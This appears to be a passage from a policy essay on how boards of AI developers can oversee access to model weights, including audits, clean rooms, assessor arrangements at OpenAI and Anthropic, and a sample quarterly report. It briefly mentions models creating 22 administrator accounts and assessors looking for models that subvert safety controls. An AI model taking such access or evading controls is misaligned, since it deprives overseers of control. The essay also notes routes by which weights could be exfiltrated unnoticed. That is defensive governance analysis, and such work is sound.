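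Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, which is slow for an AI developer. Even a rapid review would take six to eight weeks, about as long as the time between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face in OpenAI's incident. Gomez and colleagues therefore see a role for continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. This suits weight access because a program can compare the storage log with the list of jobs every day. The software also needs checking, and the periodic audit is a good way to do that.

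The tracing could take more labour than a company would normally allow for an audit. An illustrative audit plan in the paper gives each audit 80 to 100 days. At four hours a job, tracing 299 of the invented developer's jobs would take about 150 working days, and the developer would need to repeat this every quarter.

Gomez and colleagues would limit access to sensitive information by role. General auditors could read policies and similar documents on ordinary company systems. Technical auditors could examine weights and the records of security incidents, but only in a "clean room", a computer environment that has no outside connection, blocks copying and screenshots, and logs everything they do. The paper puts system logs and weights in the same category of highly sensitive technical information. A developer could grant access to them separately, because an auditor can trace what read a weight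 file without being able to open it.

Auditors who can't see enough evidence should offer only "limited" assurance, which is weaker than the "reasonable" assurance a full audit supports. An appendix lists evidence that could support reasonable assurance, with a test for each item. For example, auditors could confirm that the model a developer released is identical to the one it tested for safety, and search unredacted board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.

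The appendix has no entry specifically for records of access to weights. The closest one covers logs from production systems, and its suggested test is to investigate attacks that the company detected and blocked. An auditor who did only that would learn little about an intruder whose reads the system permitted. A developer would have to add its own test for permitted reads, such as tracing a random sample of jobs.

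### What boards and outside assessors see now

OpenAI's boards have a documented role that is much broader than reviewing access. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, multi-person approval and detailed logging. Managers present important changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not provide for either body to see the logs or a summary of them, and it does not name the person who gives the Irish board assurance.

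OpenAI's security programme includes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a set period. These audits may be the closest existing check on access controls, but the framework does not specify whether auditors trace automated reads of weights to a purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more specific about what directors receive. It requires the company to write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its security measures and how well they work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. They then send it, with internal criticism of it, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must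 approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks.

Anthropic's board also receives quarterly updates on employees' reports of possible breaches of the policy, including reports the company could not substantiate, so managers cannot drop a case from the updates by deciding it was unfounded. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review that checks only whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

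Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's objection in March that independent review happened only under narrow conditions. The Trust could request a review of the security section, but the policy entitles reviewers to the report and some answers to their questions, not to the access records behind it.

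In 2024, Anthropic listed manual monitoring of access to weights among its planned safeguards, along with automated detection and fake weights to attract intruders. It also planned for a council sponsored by executives to oversee the security programme. The current policy does not give the board or the Trust the results of this monitoring.

Outside assessors have recently gained much closer access to both companies. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. METR will publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but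 can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Those terms might let METR ask about weight access, though neither organisation is known to have put it in scope. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) had rejected that comparison a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to AI companies and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last point matters most for a board, because METR can publicise a problem but can't compel Anthropic to open a log or fix what METR finds.

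OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November 2026:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for attempts by models to subvert safety controls.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
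- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these descriptions includes records of who or what read the weights. Some assessors will see monitoring records, but those concern how models behave.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short. Under one term he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In an access audit, if a job's owner admitted that the job's stated purpose was false, Apollo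 might have to leave that out of its public report, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A board should make sure that no such restriction applies to what its own auditors tell it.

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to agree what the auditors will examine before they know the standards. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how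 they should report.

| Arrangement | Documented role | Weight-access records in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety oversight; sees important changes to the framework | Not known |
| OpenAI Ireland's board | Oversight of systemic risk in the EU | Not known |
| Anthropic's board | Receives Risk Reports and quarterly updates on possible breaches | Not provided for in the policy |
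| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives Risk Reports and briefings; can request outside review | Not provided for in the policy |
| METR at Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and practices | Not known, but the access is broad |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Study models, alignment tests and monitoring | Not in the published descriptions |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Standards for controls due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet known |

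### A limited right to query the records

A board could leave most of the review to auditors and keep the right to check some of their work. A director, or an adviser whom the board hires and can dismiss, would choose cases and search the records on the developer's premises without taking copies. No AI developer is known to have given its board this arrangement. The clean rooms that Gomez and colleagues describe would suit it, though, and OpenAI's rules for its assessors already provide for a secure on-site environment.

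At the invented developer, a quarterly visit could work as follows:

1. The developer seals its log and gives the adviser the latest fingerprint.
2. The adviser uses a computer that can search job records but cannot open weights or connect to outside networks.
3. The adviser picks 20 of the quarter's 360 cases of unusual access at random and compares the summary of each with the original records.
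4. The adviser runs any searches that directors have requested.
5. The adviser leaves with a short note for the board. A security officer can remove secrets from the note, but not unfavourable findings.

Reviewing the 20 cases would take about ten hours, at half an hour each. If managers had misdescribed 18 of the 360 cases, for instance by leaving out a missing hardware log, the adviser would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. A sample this small can test whether managers summarized the cases honestly, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a theft.

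Searches could also reveal patterns that don't show up in case-by-case summaries, such as the repeated security cases at OpenAI involving one package service. An adviser can search only the records that exist, so an auditor still has to check that the log is complete.

The strongest objection to showing directors the access records is that the records could help a thief, because they show where weights are, which programs can read them and which controls failed. Some directors also have ties to investors or other technology companies. An adviser with no such ties would be safer, and the board could borrow the rules that Anthropic's policy sets for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Those rules bar reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

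Directors who see the records might also start managing. A director who found a badly described case might tell engineers how to fix it, and might then be reluctant to criticise the result. The adviser should report findings to the whole board or a committee, which can order an investigation and leave the repairs to managers.

Delaware law gives directors a right to examine a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role. It is uncertain whether this right covers a log of access to model weights, and a director who had to sue for the log would get it too late to stop a theft. The board should therefore agree on the terms of access with managers in advance, including how soon an adviser can visit after a serious alert.

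Directors who looked at the records would also learn things they could not safely ignore. Under the Caremark duty, a director who saw evidence of a serious problem and deliberately did nothing would be in a worse position than one whom managers had misled. For that reason, some directors may prefer not to look. A board that does look should decide beforehand who must investigate the adviser's findings, and by when.

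## Which questions directors could answer

Once a board has decided who may examine the records, it has to decide what to ask about them. Somebody can check the answers only if the questions are narrow. "Are the weights safe?" is too broad, because a manager can say yes and no record could confirm it. Research on cybersecurity, the closest subject with studies of boards, suggests that directors should prepare their questions in advance.

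*Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) reports 2021 interviews with 18 senior people at large British organisations, including four outside directors and five chief information security officers. Directors often avoided technical questions because they feared looking ignorant. Most participants described the size of the security budget as the board's only real decision, and one security chief had to ask for less money and tougher questions. Apart from general audits, boards had few ways to check what they were told. The researchers found some participants through the UK's cybersecurity agency, so the sample may have been unusually interested in the subject.

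*Inexpert Supervision*, a study in the journal Management Science, drew on 41 interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants. At one company, the security chief had given the board a list of questions to ask. A consultant said that anyone can look up a good first question, and that the next four show whether a director really understands the subject. Eight of 13 directors without security expertise thought such expertise made no substantial difference to the questions directors ask. All five expert directors disagreed, as did 12 of 13 executives and consultants. Experts have an interest in valuing expertise, but the study also describes a case in which an expert director asked for an independent review of a company's security, and the security chief admitted that the review would not have happened otherwise.

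The ten questions proposed here can't replace that expertise, but a director without a security background can follow up each one by asking what total the figure comes from, who could have falsified it, and what the board would do differently if the figure were worse.

### Questions that good records can answer

| Question | Evidence | Total to count against | Who could falsify the answer | Decision |
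|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What share of weight reads had a current approved purpose? | Storage log, matched to the purpose register | All reads that went ahead, and all jobs that made them | Engineers who cite the wrong purpose; anyone who can edit the register | Whether to block unmatched jobs or narrow the register |
| 2. How many exceptions did people grant, who granted them, and how many are overdue? | Exception records with approvers and expiry dates | Every exception open during the quarter, including old ones | Approvers who keep extending the dates | Whether to change a rule or withdraw someone's power to approve |
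| 3. Who can change the rules or the log, and who did? | Permission settings and the history of changes | Every person and program with that power | Administrators of the permission system | Whose permissions to remove |
| 4. Does the inventory of copies match storage? | The inventory and a search of storage | All storage, including partners' | Whoever chooses where to search | Which copies to delete or lock down |

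For the first question, the board also needs an auditor's estimate of how many stated purposes were false.

The answer to the third question has to cover programs as well as people. A list of employees with administrator rights would have omitted all 22 accounts that models created at OpenAI.

For the fourth, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Toolkit for Boards* recommends independent audits and monthly sample checks of a company's inventory of equipment and software, with the results of the checks going to the board. A reviewer who picks copies from the inventory and looks for them in storage can find out whether the listed copies exist, but will never find an unlisted one. To find unlisted copies, the reviewer has to start from storage and check whether each large file is listed in the inventory. Directors should also ask how much storage the search covered, as OpenAI's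 late-found checkpoint shows.

### Questions that need a test or an independent review

| Question | Evidence | Total to count against | Who could falsify the answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. How long did planted misuse go unnoticed? | Start and detection times of planted tests | All tests, including those nobody noticed | A planner who chooses easy tests or warns the investigators | Whether to improve detection or reduce access |
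| 6. Is the log complete? | Independent counts of the same accesses | Every route by which weights can move | An administrator who controls both counts | How far to trust the answers to questions 1 to 4 |
| 7. Do alerts reach someone able to stop a job? | Unannounced drills | All drills, including those at night and weekends | A manager who warns the staff on call | Who may stop a job, and when software should stop it automatically |

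Directors can't answer the fifth question from ordinary records, because those records contain detection times only for misuse that somebody detected. NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), from a US association of company directors, has a sample dashboard that includes the mean time to detect an incident, but that average leaves out intruders who are never found. Planted tests avoid the problem only if the report also counts the tests that nobody noticed.

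The NACD handbook suggests that directors ask how managers validate the completeness of incident reports, including near misses. Directors could ask the same question about access logs. It would be a poor answer for managers to say they have never found a gap if they have not looked for one.

A drill for the seventh question should end when the job stops. If it ended when somebody answered the alert, OpenAI's June 2026 response would have passed even though the run continued.

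### Whether the approved purposes are acceptable

Suppose one of the invented developer's 60 purposes is to train a version of Model A without its usual refusals for a government customer. Even if every job matched the register entry, the directors could still think the company should not train this version. The access records cannot settle the eighth question, because the disagreement is about what the company ought to do.

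Directors would need a plain-language list of purposes, with the number of jobs under each and any staff objections. The list should include standing exemptions from the rules and every purpose in force during the quarter, even if it has since expired. An owner could conceal a controversial purpose with vague wording, such as "customer adaptation", so someone else should write the descriptions. The board could then forbid a kind of work, limit it or require board approval for new cases.

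Reading all 60 purposes at three minutes each would take three hours. The board could do that once a year and, in other quarters, read only the new ones and the one that covers the most jobs. It should leave individual register entries to managers, or it would be approving work it is supposed to oversee.

### Questions that access records cannot answer

The ninth question is whether any copy of the weights has ever left the company. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so no missing file would reveal a theft. A thief could also have acted before logging began, used an unlogged route, or taken the copy from a cloud partner. To rule out theft, the developer would need a complete record of every route since the weights first existed and would have to trust the administrators who kept it.

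A developer with weight enclaves could make a narrower statement. Suppose 20 gigabytes left the hypothetical developer's two research enclaves through their network exits this quarter. RAND recommended allowing for a thief who compresses a model to a tenth of its size, which would reduce a one-terabyte model to 100 gigabytes. If the meters on the exits are accurate, no such copy left that way during the quarter. But five similar quarters would add up to 100 gigabytes, so directors also need a running total.

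The statement must also account for the 12 full copies that couriers carried between enclaves, because these bypassed the network. It can't cover the third enclave, which serves customers and sends out 3,600 gigabytes a quarter, enough for 36 of the smaller copies. The directors could accurately say only that too little data for a usable copy left the two research enclaves through known exits this quarter, and that auditors accounted for every copy that couriers carried. Because the directors can't rule out a theft, they should also decide how the company would respond if a copy turned up elsewhere.

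The tenth question is whether silence means safety. A quarter without confirmed misuse is some evidence of safety, and Bayes' theorem shows how much:

```
chance of misuse after a quiet quarter  =       m × (1 − d)

-----------------------

m × (1 − d)  +  (1 − m)

m = chance of misuse, as estimated before the quarter's results
d = chance that investigators would have noticed it
```

If investigators noticed 18 of 20 planted tests, the board can be 95% confident that they would notice at least 72% of similar misuse. Suppose the chance of misuse in a quarter was 5% before the review. If investigators would notice 72% of misuse and they find none, the chance falls to about 1.5%. But if they would have only a 10% chance of noticing a skilled thief whose methods no test imitated, it falls only to 4.5%. Nobody knows the starting chance either, so directors should use the calculation to see how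 much the result depends on the tests, and not quote it as a measured risk.

NCSC also warns that a company gives staff an incentive not to report problems if it appears to value an absence of reports. NACD's *Board Level Cybersecurity Metrics* suggests asking how many incidents the company had in the last period, but a low number could reflect good security, poor detection or staff who are afraid to report. A board could say that investigators confirmed no misuse, and add how many planted tests they noticed and which kinds of misuse nobody tested. That would give it a better basis for deciding whether it could safely cut the monitoring budget after a year with few reported incidents.

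### A one-page quarterly report

Security chiefs get roughly 30 minutes with the board, and for 35% of boards the updates stay in a committee, according to AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026). IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders, but are they being heard?* (2026) put the number of directors behind the research at 17, so the 35% could represent only six boards. Half an hour is still a sensible limit and would allow about three minutes for each of the ten questions.

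The invented developer's report might look like this:

| Question | Result this quarter (illustration) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved purposes | 3,596,400 of 3.6 million jobs matched a register entry. Of the other 3,600, the policy engine refused 3,330 and let 270 run because a rule was only recording violations. | Security team |
| | In a random sample of 2,995 matched jobs, 3 had broken the rules. The likely total is between 700 and 10,500. | Auditor |
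| 2. Exceptions | Four people granted 13. Five are still open and two of those are overdue, one by 41 days. Approvers extended three expiry dates. | Security team |
| 3. Control of rules and log | Nine people and two programs can change the rules, and three people can change the log. One person can change both. Of 41 rule changes, six widened access. | Auditor |
| 4. Copies | The inventory lists 640 copies kept for more than a day. A search of 95% of storage found three more. | Auditor |
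| 5. Planted misuse | Investigators noticed 18 of 20 tests, after 45 minutes on average. They never noticed the other two. | Auditor |
| 6. Completeness of the log | The jobs' own logs lacked 1,250 of the storage log's 450 million events. Nine crashed jobs explain 1,125 of them, and nobody has explained the rest. One enclave does not log transfers between machines. | Auditor |
| 7. Stopping a job | In 11 of 12 drills, staff stopped the job within 30 minutes. The other took 95. | Auditor |
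| 8. Purposes for the board to judge | 60 in force, four of them new. The broadest covers 22% of jobs. | Register |
| 9. Data leaving | 20 gigabytes from the two research enclaves. No useful limit applies to the enclave that serves customers. | Auditor |
| 10. Unusual access | 360 cases: another record explained 310, only the job's owner explained 47, and three remain unexplained. | Security team |

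Below the table, managers would ask the directors for decisions. The directors might order an end to the two overdue exceptions, take one power away from the person who can change both the rules and the log, and set a date to start logging transfers in the remaining enclave. They should also ask who is investigating the three unexplained cases and whether any of the jobs involved is still running.

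The last column matters because the people who write security reports may have reasons to filter them. *Inexpert Supervision* includes a survey of 33 security chiefs, whose median estimate was that 40% of security chiefs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. These estimates are guesses about other people's behaviour, so they don't measure how common filtering is, but they come from people who know how such reports are written.

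A program could fill in most of the counts directly from the records, which would give managers fewer chances to adjust them. It would also save security chiefs time, some of which they could spend on the cases that a program can't explain. Most security chiefs in a survey of 42 people spent more than ten hours on each board report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), though the survey was not statistically representative.

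### How the same figures could mislead

A manager could replace the first row with one sentence, "99.99% of weight reads had an approved purpose." This is true of the reads that went ahead, if the 270 jobs that ran without a matching purpose made an average number of reads. But directors would not learn about those 270 jobs, or that thousands of the matched jobs may have broken the rules.

Percentage targets from other parts of security would make this worse. The targets in NACD's sample dashboard are for more than 98% of critical systems to require a second proof of identity at login and more than 90% of suppliers to have security agreements. Those may be reasonable for a few hundred systems or suppliers, but at the invented developer, a target of matching 98% of jobs to an approved purpose would allow 72,000 unmatched jobs a quarter. NCSC advises boards to agree a target range for each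 measure, and for weights that range should be a number of jobs rather than a percentage.

Changing which requests a report counts can make the match rate look better even if nobody at the company did anything differently. Suppose last quarter's report counted every request, including those the engine refused, and 99.9% matched. If this quarter's report counts only the reads that went ahead and the figure rises to 99.99%, the unmatched share will seem to have fallen by 90%.

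The total number of access events can also change without any decision by managers. If restarts of a large training job doubled it to 900 million while the 450,000 unmatched events stayed the same, the matched share would rise from 99.9% to 99.95%. The number of unmatched jobs would not change, which is a good reason to report it. When the counting method changes, the report should give both quarters' figures under both methods.

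Targets cause a different problem because staff can meet them without improving security. If the board asked for fewer than 1,000 unmatched jobs, the easiest way to comply would be to add a broad purpose such as "Research on Model A". The number could fall below 1,000 within a week, but an intruder could then more easily choose a purpose that fits. Approvers could eliminate overdue exceptions by extending every date, and a planner told to shorten detection times could drop the hardest tests.

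NCSC tells boards not to measure success by lower risk levels, and warns that risk figures are easy to misread in isolation. One remedy is to pair each figure with a second one that would get worse if staff improved the first without fixing the underlying problem. In the sample report, adding a catch-all purpose would raise the share of jobs under the broadest purpose, currently 22%, and extending exceptions to keep them from becoming overdue would raise the count of extended dates. An auditor should choose the planted tests and keep some of them the same each quarter, so that directors can compare results between quarters.

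Opdenbusch and colleagues cite earlier research in which security chiefs gave boards numbers they knew were worthless, because the boards demanded them. One security chief had found that leaders refused a plain request for staff time but agreed after seeing results from simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. NCSC suggests counting how many people report such emails as well as how many click on them. An AI developer could likewise count the unusual accesses that employees report, and treat a sudden fall as a reason to ask whether employees still feel able to speak up.

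### How well directors understand security reports

Most published figures measure satisfaction with security reports. *Beyond the Firewall* (Learmount, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Splunk in which 44% of security chiefs thought they adequately informed the board about progress, but only 29% of board members agreed. In NACD surveys, 43% of 158 public-company directors and 56% of 85 private-company directors called better cyber-risk reports from management very or extremely important. IT-Online reported that only 10% of 330 outside directors surveyed by the research firm Gartner were strongly confident in the value of their companies' security spending.

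A director can be satisfied with a report and still misread it. *Inexpert Supervision* found that directors without expertise generally did not see their own oversight as inadequate, so their opinions are a weak measure of their understanding. But the study also relied on interviews, and it did not test whether expert directors would have read a particular report correctly.

Modi, Kuzminykh and Ghita (2023), in *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making*, reviewed 29 academic and industry works published up to 2022. They found little that offered boards security measures in language directors could understand. Opdenbusch and colleagues mention one study of people's decisions, covering 208 sessions of a tabletop security game, 44 of them with board members. Players' backgrounds made no significant difference to how well they did. That result is some evidence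 against the case for expert directors, but choosing defences in a game is a different task from noticing what a report leaves out.

None of these studies gave directors a security report with a known flaw and counted how many noticed it. The evidence that boards struggle with such reports is therefore mostly testimony, and there is even less evidence about which format would help. The sample report above is also untested.

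A developer could test how well its own board reads the report at little cost. The auditor would write three versions of a report on a fictional quarter: an accurate one, one with a changed total, and one that omits the planted tests nobody noticed. Each director would read all three alone, in a different order, and write down what the board should do. Ten directors would be too few to generalize to other boards, but their answers would show which lines this board misreads. If most of them missed the changed total, the developer should rewrite that line before the next real report.
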